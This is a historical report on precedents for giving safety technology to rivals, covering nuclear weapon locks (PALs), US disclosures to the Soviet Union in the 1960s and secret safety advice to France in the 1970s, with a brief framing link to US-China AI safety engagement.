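# Precedents for deliberately giving safety technology to competitors and adversaries

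## Why anyone would give a rival a safety device

States and companies sometimes give a competitor or an enemy a device, a method or a warning meant to prevent accidents and misuse. The United States told the Soviet Union about locks for nuclear weapons, and it warns Chinese and Russian satellite operators when a collision in orbit looks likely. Volvo opened its seat belt patent to other carmakers. After the Bhopal gas disaster of 1984, competing chemical companies joined a common safety program. In this report, the donor is the party that gives, and the recipient is the rival meant to use the gift.

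The usual motive is that one party's accident can harm others. Two satellites that collide scatter fragments through orbits that other operators use, and a leak at one chemical plant draws regulators' attention to the rest. Nuclear accidents can also harm other countries. Plummer and Greenwood (1998), in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, count 32 accidents involving American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. Both worked at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the arming and safety systems of American warheads. None of the accidents caused a nuclear detonation, but two spread radioactive material widely, both of them abroad, at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and at Thule in Greenland in 1968. Plummer and Greenwood's definition of an accident also covers an accidental launch that could start a war, which is the kind a rival has most reason to fear.

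Donors still often refuse. China asked for weapon locks in the 1990s and did not get them. A government that helps an enemy make its warheads safer may also make the enemy more comfortable keeping them ready to fire, and explaining how a lock works may reveal something about the weapon. The same dilemma now comes up with AI. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security Without Diffusing Technology?* (2025), from the American research organization RAND, argues that Washington may again want, for its own sake, to make a competitor safer, provided the help does not also advance Chinese AI.

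### Safety, security and capability

Safety technology prevents accidents. Insensitive high explosive, for example, hardly ever detonates from fire or shock, so a bomb made with it is unlikely to explode in a burning aircraft, but it does nothing to stop a thief. Security technology prevents theft or unauthorized use, and the standard example is a coded lock on the bomb. Capability is what the weapon can do when its owner intends to use it, such as hit a target accurately.

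Official American usage is similar. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) defines safety as protecting weapons against hazards in their surroundings, and security as protecting them against theft, sabotage and unauthorized access. Coded locks come under a third heading, "use control", which covers measures that allow authorized use and prevent or delay unauthorized use. It is simpler to class these locks with security, since they protect against people rather than hazards such as fire.

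*Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters, also describes what insiders call the "always/never rule", which requires that a weapon always work when the president orders its use and never go off otherwise. A donor would like to help a rival prevent accidental or unauthorized detonations without helping its weapons work on command. This is difficult because the features that serve these two goals compete for space inside the same warhead. Insensitive explosive is heavier and bulkier than conventional explosive, so some American weapons don't use it. A donor who recommended it to a rival would soon be discussing how the rival builds its warheads.

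### How a permissive action link works

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that keeps anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. It grew out of a worry about friends. By the early 1960s the United States had spread nuclear weapons among NATO forces in Europe, some of them for allied crews to use, and Congress was pressing for firmer American control. President Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to review what locks could do. Wiesner's memorandum of May 29, 1962, which survives as an attachment to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), lists four aims that a "permissive link" might serve:

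1. to guard a weapon against a single deranged individual;
2. to satisfy the legal and political requirements of American control;
3. to stop American or allied troops from using weapons without authority in a crisis or in battle;
4. to make weapons useless to an organized group or a foreign power that seized them by force.

Wiesner ranked the aims by technical difficulty. Existing measures already met the first, at least partly. The fourth could not be met until engineers could make a weapon destroy itself when somebody tried to bypass the lock. He started from the best available equipment rather than from a single aim, and asked how much it could do and how quickly the Atomic Energy Commission, which built the warheads, could install it. He concluded that the equipment would probably be decisive against a deranged individual and would deter troops who held the weapons, though he did not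 claim that it would stop them.

Three of these aims also apply to an enemy's arsenal, which is why a lock might be worth giving away. Americans had as much reason as Soviet citizens to want Soviet warheads kept away from a deranged officer, a panicking unit or thieves. The second aim, which concerned American law and the alliance, had no Soviet counterpart.

The hardware Wiesner described was simple. Aircraft bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electro-mechanical lock that kept the weapon from working until the lock received a preset number. Bombs that could not easily take this lock would instead have a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, without which the bomb was inert. Crews would keep the plugs in safes that destroyed their contents if anyone forced them open. A week later, Kennedy chose the widest of five options, which covered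 every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO, for American and allied forces alike, at an estimated cost of about $23 million.

The American armed forces had resisted putting locks on nuclear weapons. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) reports that officers resented the suggestion that the country could not trust them, and feared that a lock might keep a weapon from working in war. Wiesner replied that such a simple device would not make the weapons less reliable, and that in an emergency headquarters could release the combination to the American officer in the field, who would then be as ready to fire as before. A foreign recipient would also worry that a lock designed by an enemy might contain a way for the enemy to jam it, so it would accept the idea of a lock more readily than the device itself.

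Category A, an early type of lock used on the Pershing missile's warhead, was an electro-mechanical switch with a single four-digit code. It allowed only 10,000 combinations, and a single code gave a commander little choice about who could unlock which weapons. Category D, a later type, accepted several six-digit codes, any of which could unlock the weapon, so headquarters could release one group of weapons and leave others locked.

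Bellovin, a computer security researcher, traces the locks up to Category F, the newest type when he wrote. Recent locks take codes of six or twelve digits, and twelve digits allow a trillion combinations. The limit on tries matters more than the length of the code, because the weapon permanently disables itself after too many wrong codes, so a thief cannot try every combination. The newest locks contain a microprocessor and take separate codes for arming, disarming, testing and changing the codes themselves.

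Some weapons also have an active protection system, which senses an attempt to reach critical components and wrecks them without a human order. This is close to what Wiesner wanted for his fourth aim.

He had also asked for future locks to sit inside the weapon's own electronics, and later designs moved that way. The reasoning, familiar from computer security, is that a lock protects the weapon and not just its case if it blocks a step that every detonation requires and a thief who takes it apart still cannot find the code inside. Bellovin, an informed outsider who worked from public documents and never held a security clearance, thought that a skilled person could have bypassed the early PALs with difficulty and that nobody could bypass Category F. Official claims are more modest. In the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), use control is meant to "prevent or delay"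 unauthorized use. The 2024 instruction keeps that wording and defines "prevent" as making an event less likely, without absolute assurance.

### How an environmental sensing device works

The earliest American bombs needed no such electronics to prevent an accidental nuclear explosion. Crews kept the capsule of nuclear material apart from the bomb and inserted it at the last moment, sometimes in the cargo bay on the way to the target. When a bomber carrying one of these weapons crashed near Albuquerque in 1950, a nuclear explosion was impossible. As fear of a surprise attack grew, the armed forces wanted complete weapons because there would be no time to assemble them. These weapons needed safety devices because the nuclear material was no longer kept separate.

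One such device, the environmental sensing device (ESD), blocks arming unless the weapon has undergone the motion of a real delivery. The Department of Defense's handbook calls the modern version a trajectory sensing subsystem and lists the accelerometer as a common component. A missile warhead that burns in a truck or falls off a crane never undergoes the sustained acceleration of a rocket launch, so the arming circuit stays open. The same is true of a stolen warhead in a warehouse, which is why the handbook says the device provides control as well as safety. Bombs are a harder problem because, as Plummer and Greenwood point out, a bomb has no obvious way to distinguish a deliberate release from an accidental one. When a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in January 1961, two bombs fell from it and the parachute of one opened. Modern American weapons therefore use two independent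 switches, called stronglinks. One responds to the right trajectory and the other to a signal that a person has to enter. The American standard allows at most a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear detonation in any credible accident before those signals arrive.

### Separability, tacit knowledge and risk compensation

How much a donor risks by sharing a safety device depends a good deal on separability, the degree to which someone can explain or transfer a safety feature without revealing or improving the capability it protects. A seat belt is highly separable, since a rival carmaker who copies one learns nothing about the engine. Automatic emergency braking is less separable because the cameras, radar and software that stop a car before a collision are also useful for building a self-driving car.

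Information about preventing weapons accidents can be surprisingly open. According to Bellovin, the signal pattern that opens an American stronglink is unclassified. Secrecy would add nothing, because publishing the pattern doesn't make lightning any more likely to reproduce it. A lock has to stop people, who can use what they learn about it, so the American rules restrict that information. The Department of Energy has one category of sensitive information, Sigma 15, for the design of use control systems and another, Sigma 14, for the weapons' vulnerabilities and ways around their protections. The Department of Defense bars anyone with access to Sigma 14 from the two-person teams that can get at a weapon. A detailed explanation of a lock can therefore endanger the donor's own arsenal even when it adds nothing to the recipient's firepower.

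Some safety lessons can be shared without handing over a device. Engineers in the 1950s assumed that solder would melt in a fire and break the circuit, or that a short circuit would disable the weapon. Plummer and Greenwood call some of these assumptions grossly misleading, because a short circuit may instead spread the damage unpredictably. A donor could pass on that warning in a sentence, without a blueprint. On AI, RAND similarly considers talks about risk management protocols or incident reporting safer than technical cooperation.

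Tacit knowledge is know-how that nobody can fully write down and that people pass on by working together. A mechanic can fit a seat belt from a drawing, but getting emergency brakes to ignore a plastic bag and stop for a child takes judgment that engineers develop over years of testing, much of it learned from experienced colleagues. When a safety measure depends on tacit knowledge, the two sides have to meet, perhaps repeatedly, which is difficult for enemies to arrange. RAND takes the PAL precedent as evidence that earlier contact between specialists can be critical to later cooperation.

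A safety device that works can still reduce harm less than expected because of risk compensation, in which people take more risks because the device makes them seem less dangerous. A driver who trusts the automatic brakes may follow the car in front more closely or glance at a phone. Something similar helped PALs win acceptance. In Bellovin's account, the generals came round when they saw that the locks would let them place nuclear weapons near the front line with less danger that Soviet troops would capture and use them. The military thus used part of the added security to gain the option of bolder deployment. A donor has to allow for the same response from a recipient, whose deployments it does not control.

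### Four questions for every case

Each case study below covers what the donor transferred (an idea, a working device, data, money or training), why the donor wanted its rival to have it, what stood in the way (law, secrecy, cost or the recipient's suspicion), and what evidence shows that the transfer worked.

The last question is the hardest to answer, because success consists of accidents that do not happen. Even the American record is less informative than it looks, because the first stronglinks came after the crashes at Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule. Plummer and Greenwood date them to about 25 years before their 1998 paper. Older safeguards, and perhaps luck, must explain the outcome of those crashes. A rival may keep its accidents secret, and then the best evidence is whether it built the device, installed it and changed its routines. Installation alone can take a long time, even for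 the inventor. Bellovin reports that in 1974, twelve years after Kennedy's order, some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no PAL, and that in 1981 half of the PALs in service were still mechanical combination locks.

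## The United States tells the Soviet Union about nuclear weapon locks, 1961–1963

Between 1961 and 1963 the Kennedy administration told the Soviet Union that the United States was fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks described above. It shared the general idea but not a device. Officials hoped that Soviet engineers would build their own locks once they knew that such locks were possible and that the American armed forces would accept them.

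### From a magazine article to a meeting in Chicago

The disclosure began in 1961, when the *Saturday Evening Post*, a weekly magazine with millions of readers, published an article written with the Pentagon's help. Anyone at the Soviet embassy could buy a copy, so the information could reach Moscow without a formal decision to send it. The United States had barely begun to install the locks on its own weapons at the time, and Kennedy did not order them for the weapons in Europe until June 1962.

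The United States took a more deliberate step in December 1962, when John McNaughton, the general counsel of the Department of Defense, spoke openly about PALs in a speech at Ann Arbor, Michigan. McNaughton was a lawyer whose work included arms control. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Arms Control and Disarmament* (1962), the transcript of a closed hearing that September, lists him beside Paul Nitze, the assistant secretary who represented the Pentagon on the subject. After the speech, American diplomats drew it to the attention of their Soviet counterparts. Officials in Moscow might otherwise have missed it or dismissed it as public relations.

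Officials briefed a group of American academics, who raised PALs at the 1963 Pugwash conference, one of a series of meetings at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed weapons and disarmament as private individuals. The conference took place in Dubrovnik, Yugoslavia, from September 20 to 25 (Pugwash, 1963), a few weeks after the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. Three Soviet scholars, two of them members of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, sat on the committee that ran the conferences and had the standing to take an idea home to their government. The Americans could explain the locks and answer questions without committing the U.S. government to anything.

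McNaughton also met Soviet officials in Chicago in 1963, where the two governments could discuss the matter in person. There are also reports of an American film about the two-man rule, which forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon, but the film is the least certain part of this history. If Soviet officials did see it, they learned about a procedure that any army could adopt without new electronics.

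### The argument inside the government

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when Soviet missiles in Cuba brought the two countries close to war, left American officials afraid that somebody might use a nuclear weapon without orders. The case for telling the Soviets about the locks drew on that fear. McNaughton gave his speech less than two months after the crisis.

Soviet records later showed how reasonable that fear was. *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations* (Kramer, 1995) describes how much authority General Issa Pliev, the Soviet commander in Cuba, had over nuclear weapons. Some weeks before the crisis, the Soviet defense minister, Rodion Malinovskii, considered letting Pliev fire tactical nuclear missiles, short-range weapons for use against troops, if the Americans invaded and Pliev lost contact with Moscow. Malinovskii's staff prepared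 a written order, but he never signed it. During the crisis he sent two cables forbidding any use of nuclear weapons without Moscow's explicit approval. Pliev nevertheless asked on October 26 for permission to move warheads closer to the missiles and to prepare the tactical missiles for launch if an invasion came. Moscow refused both requests. (The text of Pliev's cable is missing, so Kramer reconstructs it from Moscow's reply and later statements by former Soviet officials.)

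The rules controlling the Soviet warheads in Cuba held. Kramer quotes the colonel who ran the warhead store there, who said that missile officers needed orders from the General Staff and that his own officers needed separate special codes before they could release a warhead. Pliev would therefore have had to persuade people all along the chain of command, but if they had agreed, no device on the weapons would have stopped them. American officials knew little of this in 1962, so they argued from a general sense of danger rather than knowledge of what Pliev had asked for.

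Others in the government objected that locks might make the Soviet force more dangerous, which is the risk compensation argument applied to alerts. At the time, the Soviet Union guarded against unauthorized use largely by storing warheads apart from their missiles, as it did in Cuba and, according to Kramer, had long done with its tactical weapons in Eastern Europe. This was an advantage for the United States, because stored warheads could not be used in a surprise attack, and moving them took time, during which the United States might notice. Locks would let Soviet leaders put the warheads on the missiles early in a crisis, or keep them there permanently, and the objectors feared that the Soviet Union would then go on full alert more readily. They had an American example, since generals had warmed to PALs partly because the locks let them place weapons nearer the front.

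Locks could also reduce the pressure to act quickly in a crisis, because they let weapons stand ready with little risk of misuse. A country that keeps its warheads in storage may lose many of them to a single attack, so it has a reason to rush them out, or even to fire first, when war looks likely. It isn't obvious whether this benefit outweighs the risk that locks make leaders bolder, and later events don't settle the question. Podvig (2025), a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, notes that the early Soviet intercontinental missiles were few and could not stay at a high degree of readiness. Their successors could stand fueled in silos for long periods, and Soviet readiness rose. Better missiles are enough to explain that change, so it is not evidence that locks made Soviet leaders bolder.

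Officials also worried that the public would think they were giving away secrets. Even before the crisis, John Stennis, who chaired the Senate hearing, had opened it by warning that the country could not afford "a reckless gamble with our national security". He was talking about arms control agreements, which would have bound the Soviet Union as well. Sharing information about locks did not bind the Soviet Union to anything, and a hostile senator could have called it a gift to the enemy.

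This may help explain why the administration relied so much on open channels. An article or public speech could include only what the government was willing to make public, so the administration's defenders could say it had shared no secrets. Using open channels also meant that Moscow did not have to ask for help or acknowledge receiving any.

### Why a general idea was enough

Thomas Schelling, an economist whose work shaped American thinking about arms control, remarked that the concept of a permissive action link (PAL) was easy to grasp. A PAL keeps a weapon inert until someone enters a code that headquarters holds. A Soviet physicist who heard this description in Dubrovnik would have understood the idea without a drawing.

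Schelling exaggerated, though, if his remark implies that hearing the idea was most of what a country needed to build the locks. A designer still has to put the lock where a thief cannot simply bypass it, and make it reliable enough that commanders will trust it in war. Headquarters also needs a way to get the right codes to many scattered units while an enemy is attacking its communications. The concept doesn't solve these problems, and the United States was still replacing its own early solutions two decades later.

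The Soviet Union could do that work itself, because it had experienced weapon designers and its forces already used codes. Podvig explains that an early Soviet order to release weapons included authorization codes, which the unit compared with codes that the General Staff had distributed in advance. People did the checking, and nothing physically blocked the weapon. A PAL makes the same comparison inside the weapon, so an officer cannot ignore the result. This was a small change for a military that already checked codes, and it could use its own equipment, which it had no reason to suspect of hidden American tricks.

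Soviet leaders also learned from the disclosure that an American president had imposed locks despite his armed forces' doubts about their reliability, which Soviet engineers could not have worked out on their own. Soviet generals were likely to raise the same doubts, and anyone in Moscow who wanted locks could now answer that the Americans had accepted them. The technical details would have added little to that argument, and they were the part of the disclosure that could hurt the United States.

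Moscow also had a reason to be interested in PALs on American weapons. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, points out that the Soviet Union found the prospect of German access to nuclear weapons extremely threatening less than 20 years after the Second World War. A lock whose code stayed in American hands partly addressed that fear, whether or not Moscow ever built locks of its own. It doesn't seem to have reassured Moscow much. Kramer reports that in January 1965 the leaders of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet alliance in Eastern Europe, were still threatening countermeasures against a NATO plan that they thought would give West Germany access to nuclear-armed missiles.

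### What the Soviet Union installed

Soviet weapons eventually got locks. Kramer writes that the Soviet Union began building electronic features that blocked unauthorized use into its strategic (long-range) missiles in the second half of the 1960s, and that its tactical weapons had them by the early to mid-1970s. Podvig says only that devices similar to PALs came much later than the first Soviet weapons. By September 1991, all Soviet long-range weapons, on land and at sea, had electronic locks that needed special codes from the Soviet leadership, according to two specialists, Bruce Blair and a colleague named Pavlov, cited in the Los Angeles Times (1991).

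The evidence that the Soviet Union installed locks is stronger than the evidence for when it first did so. Writers who put Soviet adoption in the late 1960s have relied on inference and on a later article by Vladimir Tolubko, a senior commander of the Soviet missile forces. Kramer's notes list a Tolubko article in the military newspaper *Krasnaya zvezda*, dated November 19, 1963. If that date is right, the article is too early to confirm that the missiles had locks by the end of the decade. It could show at most what a Soviet commander was willing to write shortly after the American disclosure.

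Some of these devices may also not have been PALs in the strict sense. Bellovin distinguishes a PAL, which sits inside the weapon behind a tamper-resistant barrier, from a lock on the system that launches it. A launch lock can stop a crew from firing a missile, but it stays behind with the missile if thieves detach the warhead. Kramer describes features built into missiles, and the Los Angeles Times describes codes that the leadership must send before anyone can fire. Both descriptions would fit launch locks. A launch lock might be good enough to stop a local commander from firing without orders, the danger that the Cuban missile crisis had made vivid, but it would do much less against theft.

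The locks protected the Soviet leadership against disobedience from below, but even a perfect lock would open for a usurper who had the codes. In August 1991, hard-liners tried to take power from the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev. Blair told the Los Angeles Times that three senior commanders had agreed among themselves to disobey any launch order from the plotters, and that he found it "unsettling" that so much had depended on individual officers.

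### Whether the disclosure caused the Soviet locks

The timing suggests that American information had some effect, since Soviet missiles began to get locks a few years after US officials talked about them in 1962 and 1963. But the Cuban missile crisis, only weeks before McNaughton's speech, also gave Soviet leaders strong reasons to want tighter control, so timing alone cannot show how much each contributed.

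Kramer describes how Pliev's requests and two other episodes persuaded Soviet leaders that they needed technical barriers in addition to storing warheads separately. At the height of the crisis Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, urged Moscow to launch a nuclear strike on the United States if American troops invaded. This alarmed Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, because he had earlier seriously considered giving Castro command of the Soviet forces on the island, including their tactical nuclear missiles. The next day Soviet troops shot down an American reconnaissance plane, although their instructions were to fire only at attacking planes. Khrushchev wrongly believed that Castro had given the order. Leonid Brezhnev, who replaced Khrushchev in 1964, was just as determined to keep control in Moscow.

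The Soviet program also looks different from the American one, so if Soviet planners borrowed the idea of a lock, they did not copy the American plan for using it. Kennedy's order began with weapons in Europe, many of them meant for allied crews. The Soviet Union gave its allies missiles and aircraft that could carry nuclear weapons but kept the warheads in bunkers under its own guards. Kramer quotes an East European officer who said that nobody from his side was allowed in. Moscow relied mainly on keeping its allies out of the bunkers, so it had less need than Washington for locks to guard against allied use. It fitted locks to its long-range missiles first and to its tactical weapons several years later, roughly the reverse of the American sequence.

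A Soviet memorandum citing the Ann Arbor speech or the Dubrovnik talks would be much better evidence than anything cited here. Kramer warned in 1995 that the most important documents on Soviet nuclear command were all in Moscow, where conditions for researchers were highly unsatisfactory. The available evidence shows that Soviet officials had several chances to learn about PALs, that Soviet weapons later had locks, and that Soviet leaders had good reasons to want them anyway. They would probably have built locks without American prompting. The disclosure may have led them to do so sooner or helped somebody win an argument in Moscow, but nobody can say how much difference it made. It also had few drawbacks, because the United States revealed so little. Even a small chance of helping arguably outweighed them, unless there was a large danger that locks would make the Soviet Union more willing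 to put its weapons on alert.

### How slowly the United States locked its own weapons

Kennedy's order did not put good locks on American weapons quickly, as the mechanical locks still in service in 1981 suggest. The PAL program was still new when Soviet officials heard about it in 1963, and most of the improvements came later. The Soviet Union eventually went further than the United States at sea. Blair and Pavlov listed the locks on Soviet long-range weapons as a difference from American practice, and the missiles on American submarines had no such locks during the Cold War.

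Bellovin argues that the best-known story about American carelessness with nuclear codes concerns a launch lock rather than a PAL. Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote that the Air Force for years set the launch code of its Minuteman intercontinental missiles to eight zeros so that the code would never delay a launch. The Air Force has denied ever using such a code. Bellovin respects Blair's work and does not dispute the zeros, but he argues that Blair confused the two kinds of lock. The code in the story belonged to the system that fires the missile, not to the warhead. PALs were meant for weapons in allied hands or near the front, and in Bellovin's view they had nothing to do with American crews in missile silos.

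If Blair was right about the zeros, they show how strongly the armed forces disliked anything that might get in the way of an ordered launch. Bellovin was not particularly surprised by the code, because the Pentagon worried a great deal that a faulty lock or a muddled procedure would keep weapons from working in a war.

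## Secret nuclear safety advice to France in the 1970s

In 1972, American and French weapon specialists began meeting secretly to discuss how to prevent nuclear weapons accidents. This went further than the disclosure to the Soviet Union because both sides described their own practices. During the same years, the United States helped France with its missiles and France asked for help with its warheads, so the case also shows how hard it is to keep safety separate from other weapons assistance.

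The public learned of the program in 1989 from "The Covert French Connection", a *Foreign Policy* article by the Princeton political scientist Richard Ullman, who had interviewed more than 100 former officials. According to the Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*, a later history that includes the declassified American documents, Ullman was right on the main points, but the help began earlier than he wrote.

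### An ally with its own bomb

France tested its first nuclear weapon in 1960 and left NATO's military command in 1966, though it remained an ally. The United States could put locks on the nuclear weapons it had assigned to NATO and keep the codes, but it had no control over French weapons. It could only offer advice about them, and for most of the 1960s it did not want to.

Some senior officials feared that a French force would start an arms race in Western Europe or even trigger a nuclear war. Others were worried about Germany. *The French Bomb, with Secret U.S. Help* (Burr, 2011) quotes a letter in which Kennedy told the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, that American aid to France would make the Germans significantly more likely to want their own nuclear weapons. Lyndon Johnson's White House formalized the refusal to provide aid in April 1964.

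Richard Nixon, who became president in 1969, wanted better relations with France and thought that a more effective French force would help the United States against the Soviet Union. In December 1969 the French armaments ministry asked the Pentagon for help with ballistic missiles. Two months later Nixon met the French president, Georges Pompidou, and decided to be "forthcoming". In 1970 France also raised the subject of nuclear safety again, after breaking off talks about it in the 1960s. American officials were receptive, partly because they would learn something about the French arsenal from such talks.

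The safety proposal caused less argument in Washington than the missile request. In March 1971 Nixon approved both, though he limited the missile help to improving the missiles France already had. Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, had recommended the package as a "political gesture to Paris" that would not commit the United States to a major change in nuclear policy.

### What the Americans could discuss

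In November 1971, Secretary of State William Rogers sent the American embassy in Paris the terms for the safety talks (Rogers, 1971, *Cable from William P. Rogers to American Embassy Paris*). They were in a letter from John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, to Jean Blancard, the French official in charge of armaments. Foster listed the procedures and systems that the two sides could discuss. He ruled out Restricted Data, which covers weapon design, and Formerly Restricted Data, which is still secret despite its name and includes information about how the United States stores its weapons and keeps them safe.

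The Americans were therefore supposed to discuss safety while withholding most of what their government knew about it. They could explain the principle of a PAL but not the details, roughly the same limit the Kennedy administration had set with Moscow. In practice, they may have shared more. A State Department memorandum of December 1971 contained a loophole that, according to the Wilson Center account, suggests the Americans would disclose some Formerly Restricted Data.

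Before the safety talks could begin, American law required officials to brief the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the committee of Congress that oversaw nuclear matters. They also had to win over its chairman, Senator John Pastore. The first talks took place in June 1972, fifteen months after Nixon had approved them and a year after missile specialists had begun helping France improve its rockets. In *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Laird to President Nixon*, Laird, the outgoing secretary of defense, attributed the later start of the safety talks to the need to brief the committee.

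The two governments had agreed to tell no third party about the talks, but the Americans kept the British informed anyway.

### How negative guidance worked

In the summer of 1973, the French defense minister, Robert Galley, asked the United States for negative guidance, which means telling a recipient whether its own ideas are on the right track without giving it designs. His engineers were having trouble with the trigger for a nuclear warhead. Galley met Kissinger secretly in California on August 31. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, the State Department's record of the meeting, opens with the cover story Kissinger would give if the press found out, which was that Galley had stopped on his way back from Tahiti. "We can critique what you are doing," Kissinger then told Galley. "We can say, 'That's the wrong way.'"

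The surviving French requests for negative guidance concern warheads, missiles and submarines, but the method would work equally well for safety. In an invented example, two rival hotels each keep their guests' valuables in a safe, and the manager of the first has promised the owners never to reveal how hers is protected. The manager of the second wants to prevent any employee from opening his safe alone. He tells her that he plans to give half of the combination to each of two employees and keep a full copy in the reception desk. She answers that splitting the combination is a good idea and that he should think again about the copy.

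He now knows that half of his plan is sound and which part to fix. He doesn't know where she keeps her own copy, or that she changes her combination every week, because he never asked. She has more or less kept her promise. She has also learned how his safe works and that, for now, anyone who searches the reception desk can open it.

The recipient therefore has to reveal more than the donor does. France could tolerate this, and it suited the United States, which wanted to know more about the French arsenal. An enemy would find it much harder to accept, because it would have to describe its weapons' weak points to the country they were aimed at.

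Burr compares the method to the game of twenty questions. Each yes or no can at best halve the remaining possibilities, so ten well-chosen questions can pick out one design from about a thousand, and twenty can pick out one from about a million. But the right design must already be on the list, so the method helps beginners very little. It is much more useful to engineers who have narrowed a problem to a few plausible solutions, as the French may well have done after more than a decade of testing.

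### Whether it respected the law

The Atomic Energy Act limited what officials could tell a foreign government about weapon design. Kissinger believed that criticizing French ideas did not require Congress's consent, apparently because it would not transfer American information directly. Galley readily agreed, saying that choosing between two kinds of trigger did not require congressional approval. The argument has some merit, because an experienced engineer can often spot a flaw in someone else's plan from general knowledge and point it out without revealing a secret.

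But the argument fails if the answer depends on secret knowledge. If the Americans knew from their own tests that only one of two triggers would work, telling the French which one to choose would reveal the result of those tests, even if an American only shook his head.

In September 1973, Kissinger's deputy, Scowcroft, told him in *Memorandum From the President's Deputy Assistant for National Security Affairs* that negative guidance on warheads was apparently the most urgent French need and would save France the most time and money. But it ran into the restrictions on Restricted Data, and the Pentagon was uneasy about going ahead without a formal decision by the president. Two years later, when the French were still asking, another Kissinger aide, Helmut Sonnenfeldt, told them that the White House had not approved negative guidance on the trigger because it might violate the Atomic Energy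 Act.

The limits would also have been hard to enforce. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation, 'Visit of French Defense Minister Galley; Strategic Programs'* (1973) summarizes a talk in which Foster proposed to look at French designs and offer suggestions, which already goes beyond saying yes or no. Some of Ullman's interviewees admitted that nobody knew what American scientists told their French colleagues over lunch and dinner once they had permission to talk. Tacit knowledge passes between people in such conversations, and written guidelines can do little to prevent it.

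Ullman concluded from his interviews that the French did eventually get negative guidance on warheads. The American documents up to 1975 show only requests, delays and refusals, so the approval may have come later, perhaps under President Jimmy Carter, when, according to Ullman, the cooperation was probably most intense. WMD Junction's *US-French Nuclear Cooperation* reports that Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, who became French president in 1974, mentioned the technique in his memoirs, which gives Ullman's conclusion some support from the French side.

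### Whether safety opened the door to wider help

The missile help began modestly. Laird lists propulsion, hydraulic and electrical systems, quality control and safety procedures for ignition. The Americans refused to share a navigation system that steers by the stars, because it could have made French missiles accurate enough to attack Soviet weapons. France kept asking for more, and in July 1972 it wanted help with its next generation of missiles and with making warheads smaller. In March 1973 Nixon approved information on protecting missiles against the effects of nuclear explosions. In June 1975 President Gerald Ford allowed the Pentagon to discuss missiles that carry several warheads, provided that the information did not help France aim each warhead at a different target. He also approved "basic knowledge" about how materials behave in nuclear weapons.

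France asked for and received missile help before safety advice, so the dates don't fit the idea that cooperation on safety led to cooperation on weapons. France did not need a harmless subject to open talks, and the pressure for more help came mainly through the missile program.

The safety talks did extend to other subjects, however. The State Department's Spiers (1973), in *Memorandum from Ronald I Spiers to the Deputy Secretary of Defense*, suggested that a third round could finish the remaining safety questions and also take up French underground nuclear testing. Ford's directive of June 1975 combined the same two subjects. The Office of the Historian's *France, 1973–1976* describes it as an expansion of the safety talks, and the Wilson Center history cites it for Ford's order to study how the United States could help France test underground. There was a safety case for such help, since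 France was still testing in the atmosphere when Galley asked for it in 1973, and underground tests release far less fallout. But they would also let France go on developing warheads. A donor who agrees to discuss "safety" will keep meeting subjects like this, which bear on both safety and weapons development.

American officials also treated safety advice as a bargaining chip. In March 1974, after a quarrel with France at an energy conference in Washington, a Pentagon official named Walsh recommended in *Memorandum From the Deputy Director* that the United States refuse new missile requests and warn the French that it might suspend both the existing missile help and the safety talks. A general who read the memorandum wanted to suspend both immediately. If the talks were meant to protect Americans from a French accident, stopping them would hurt the United States too. Walsh also found that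 the Americans thought French safety was already adequate and that they had little left to learn from the exchanges, which helps explain why they would risk so little by making the threat.

The cooperation program's larger aim was political from the start. In *Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of Defense for International Security Affairs*, McAuliffe recalled that the American embassy in Paris had presented the program in 1969 and 1970 as a way to draw France back toward NATO. France later planned with NATO commanders for wartime cooperation and settled an American claim over the cost of the 1966 troop withdrawal from France. McAuliffe could not say whether the program had caused either.

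### What France gained and how the secret came out

The early talks impressed the American team. Spiers reported in January 1973 that French safety practice was on a par with American practice, which suggests that France had less to gain than a beginner would. Still, Walsh reported in 1974 that the French said their safety designs had benefited from the exchanges. The French wanted to go into greater depth and add new topics, such as personnel training and ways to keep the two countries' missile submarines from interfering with each other.

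The evidence that the help was useful is stronger than in the Soviet case, because the French said it was, but it is still thin. French officials who wanted more American help had a reason to praise what they had received, and no document cited here names a device or procedure that France changed as a result. The Americans judged French safety largely by what the French chose to tell them. French records might show whether the help was useful, but Burr notes that legal restrictions keep them closed.

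Within a day of the publication of Ullman's article in May 1989, the administration of George H. W. Bush confirmed that the United States had shared some nuclear weapon information with France since 1972. Ullman had written that the cooperation "almost certainly has violated U.S. law". *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that the administration denied the cooperation was illegal. The safety talks began in 1972, but the missile help had started earlier.

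The French defense ministry also confirmed the technical help, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1989), but insisted that French nuclear forces did not depend on foreign technology. France had long presented its force as entirely homegrown. The form of the American help made that claim easier to maintain, because engineers who are told only that an idea is wrong still have to find the right one themselves.

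## American and Russian weapon laboratories after the Soviet collapse

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left nuclear warheads in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, and its weapon institutes were running short of money. The United States responded with far more help than it had given Moscow in the 1960s. The Nunn-Lugar program paid for equipment that stays outside the weapon, such as armored blankets and secure railcars. The Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, based on an agreement signed in December 1994, brought weapon specialists from both countries together to discuss how to protect warheads from accidents and theft.

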